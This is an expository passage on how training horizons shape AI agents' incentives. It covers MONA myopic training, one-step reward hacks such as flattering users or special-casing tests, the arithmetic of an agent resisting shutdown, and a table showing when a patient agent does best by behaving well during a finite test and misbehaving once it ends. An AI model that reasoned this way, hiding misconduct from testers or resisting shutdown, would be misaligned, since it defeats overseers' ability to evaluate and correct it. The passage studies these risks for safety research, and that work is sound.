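MONA can address slow harms through the overseer's approval. An overseer who foresees that an action will damage a river can lower the action's score immediately. Harms the overseer doesn't foresee still go unpenalised, so the method protects much better against schemes than against side effects. However, a myopic agent has no reason to seek out actions whose harms the overseer would miss, unless those actions raise its score at the current step.

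MONA does not protect against hacks that need only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear, or writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step smaller than any single action that could do unacceptable harm, but concede that this may be a severe restriction for very capable agents. Limiting each step also does not limit the combined effect of many steps. *Position* (2025) argues that regulation of AI agents should be based on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously.

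A myopic agent also still has reason to increase its reward within its horizon. Suppose an agent with 100 steps left earns 1 per step, and someone may be about to switch it off. If it can prevent this by giving up the reward from ten steps, it gets 90 for certain, so it resists whenever the chance of shutdown is above 10%. A myopic agent may also serve someone else's long-term plan if that person rewards it at every step.

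Myopia may also make agents less useful, since much valuable work requires early effort for later results. Thornley warns that developers may build agents that are useful but unwilling to be shut down. Farquhar and colleagues argue that judging a plan is easier than devising one, so an agent trained on approval could still far exceed human performance. But it would miss good strategies that its overseer can't follow, such as AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players until later in the game's analysis. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they considered easier to detect and correct.

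Heath's pilot experiments give an early idea of how much performance suffers when the overseer is itself a trained model. None of the learned overseers led to much hacking, and the best run had none, but its agent showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the gap to too little training, since the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. That is plausible, but the absence of hacking then proves little, because an agent that rarely manages to push one block into the hole is unlikely to have learned the trick for getting two in.

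A designer can compromise by letting the agent optimise over the next M steps and using approval for later steps. In the grid, longer horizons made the agent more competent but also made the hack more likely. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good results without hacking.

The hardest objection is that an agent may not end up with the same horizon as the criterion it was trained on. Suppose a cleaning robot trains in ten-minute episodes, with nothing carried over from one to the next. A robot whose goal is clean floors for the next ten minutes will behave the same way in training as one whose goal is clean floors forever, so both will earn the same reward. Farquhar and colleagues accept this point. Their method removes the incentive that training creates for multi-step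 hacks, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained agent won't attempt one for some other reason.

One can reply that myopic training at least discourages any scheme that sacrifices immediate reward. If a step towards a distant goal loses 1 unit of reward now, one-step training penalizes the step for that loss and never credits it for the later reward. It does not discourage schemes that lose no reward during training, or those that the agent has no opportunity to begin until later.

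Thorstad is optimistic for a different reason: the known cases of agents learning the wrong goal are far from catastrophic, and many involve very simple systems. Language models understand what people want, and when Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused. If capable systems do learn the intended goals, the objection from inheritance is much weaker, but so is the case for making them myopic. The loan model, however, never mentioned nationality, which illustrates why a model's answers are weak evidence about its behaviour.

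### Unlimited patience

Limit-average reward lies at the other extreme from myopia. It is unaffected by rewards over any finite period, so an agent that earns 1 for each day of safe water in a city could supply unsafe water for thirty years and still be optimal, provided that it then runs the system as well as it could have from the start. Its average reward would fully recover even though many of the people who drank the water would suffer lasting harm.

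This policy is provably optimal, but that is only weak evidence that a real agent would behave this way. An indifferent agent has no reason to avoid harm but no motive to cause it either, and training on finite runs would penalise thirty bad years.

The agent has a motive to cause harm if doing so brings a permanent improvement, because under limit-average reward any lasting gain outweighs any finite loss. If thirty years of unsafe water would permanently raise the share of safe days from 99.9% to 99.91%, every optimal policy makes that trade. This is also a theorem, but it applies to real systems only if they can predict consequences over such long periods and distinguish two such similar averages. Current training methods don't guarantee either ability, so an agent trained on average reward would probably be much less extreme than an optimal one.

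The same reasoning applies to shutdown. If shutdown is permanent and nothing else threatens the average, an optimal agent will accept any finite loss of reward to prevent it. This is Thornley's trade-off without an upper limit. If the agent is instead switched off for a year and restarted unchanged, its limit average stays the same, so it has no reason to resist or to cooperate. A criterion that breaks ties by early reward, such as bias, would favour resistance whenever the pause loses reward. Operators also often shut a system down to change it, and a change that lowers its long-run average under its present reward is a permanent loss.

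### What a finite test can show

Under limit-average reward, an overseer can't tell whether an agent's policy is optimal or disastrous, however long it watches, if the best and worst possible averages are both still achievable. In that case, a policy that does badly for the first N steps and then behaves optimally is still optimal, while one that does perfectly for N steps and then ruins everything has the worst average possible.

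This theorem concerns policies that may depend on time or history, and it fails for simpler agents. In a deterministic environment with 1,000 states, an agent whose action depends only on the current state, and not on chance, must return to an earlier state within 1,000 steps. It then repeats the same loop forever, so a test of that length reveals its entire future from that starting point. Each bit of memory doubles the number of steps the overseer may have to watch, and with twenty bits the bound is about a billion steps. Real agents that keep notes or can read a calendar have far more memory than that, so it is safe to infer that no practical test could exhaust their possible behaviour.

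Under discounting, a finite test can determine an agent's score almost exactly. At γ = 0.99, for example, rewards after step 1,000 barely affect the score. An agent that passes such a test may still do great harm at step 1,001, because that harm would barely lower its score.

The problem gets worse if the agent knows about the test. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 per step by behaving well and 2 by misbehaving. During a test of 1,000 steps, the overseer notices misconduct after ten steps and shuts the agent down permanently, but nobody checks after the test.

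| Criterion | Value of misbehaving at once | Value of waiting until the test is over |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 19.1 | 100.0 |
| Limit average | 0 | 2 |

An agent with γ below about 0.933 reveals itself during the test, while a more patient one passes and misbehaves afterwards. Patience also determines how much reward the agent will give up to prepare for the later misconduct. If that misconduct requires preparation at the first step of the test, the agent with γ = 0.99 will give up at most 0.0043 for it, and the agent with limit-average reward will give up any finite amount.

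In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider testing unlikely to uncover dangerous tendencies in sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods, because such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control, whatever criterion produced the long horizon. They propose that developers should not be allowed to build these agents. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, describes the tester's dilemma, which is that finding out whether a system would evade human control may require giving it the opportunity to do so.

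Deception and prefix-independence need different remedies. A test that the agent can't distinguish from ordinary use would help against deception, because the agent couldn't behave well only when tested. It wouldn't help against prefix-independence, because a finite record doesn't determine the long-run average, even if the agent isn't deceptive. To address prefix-independence, the overseer must either know something about the agent besides its record, such as a limit on its memory, or replace the average with a requirement that a finite record can violate, such as a maximum wait that applies from the first step.
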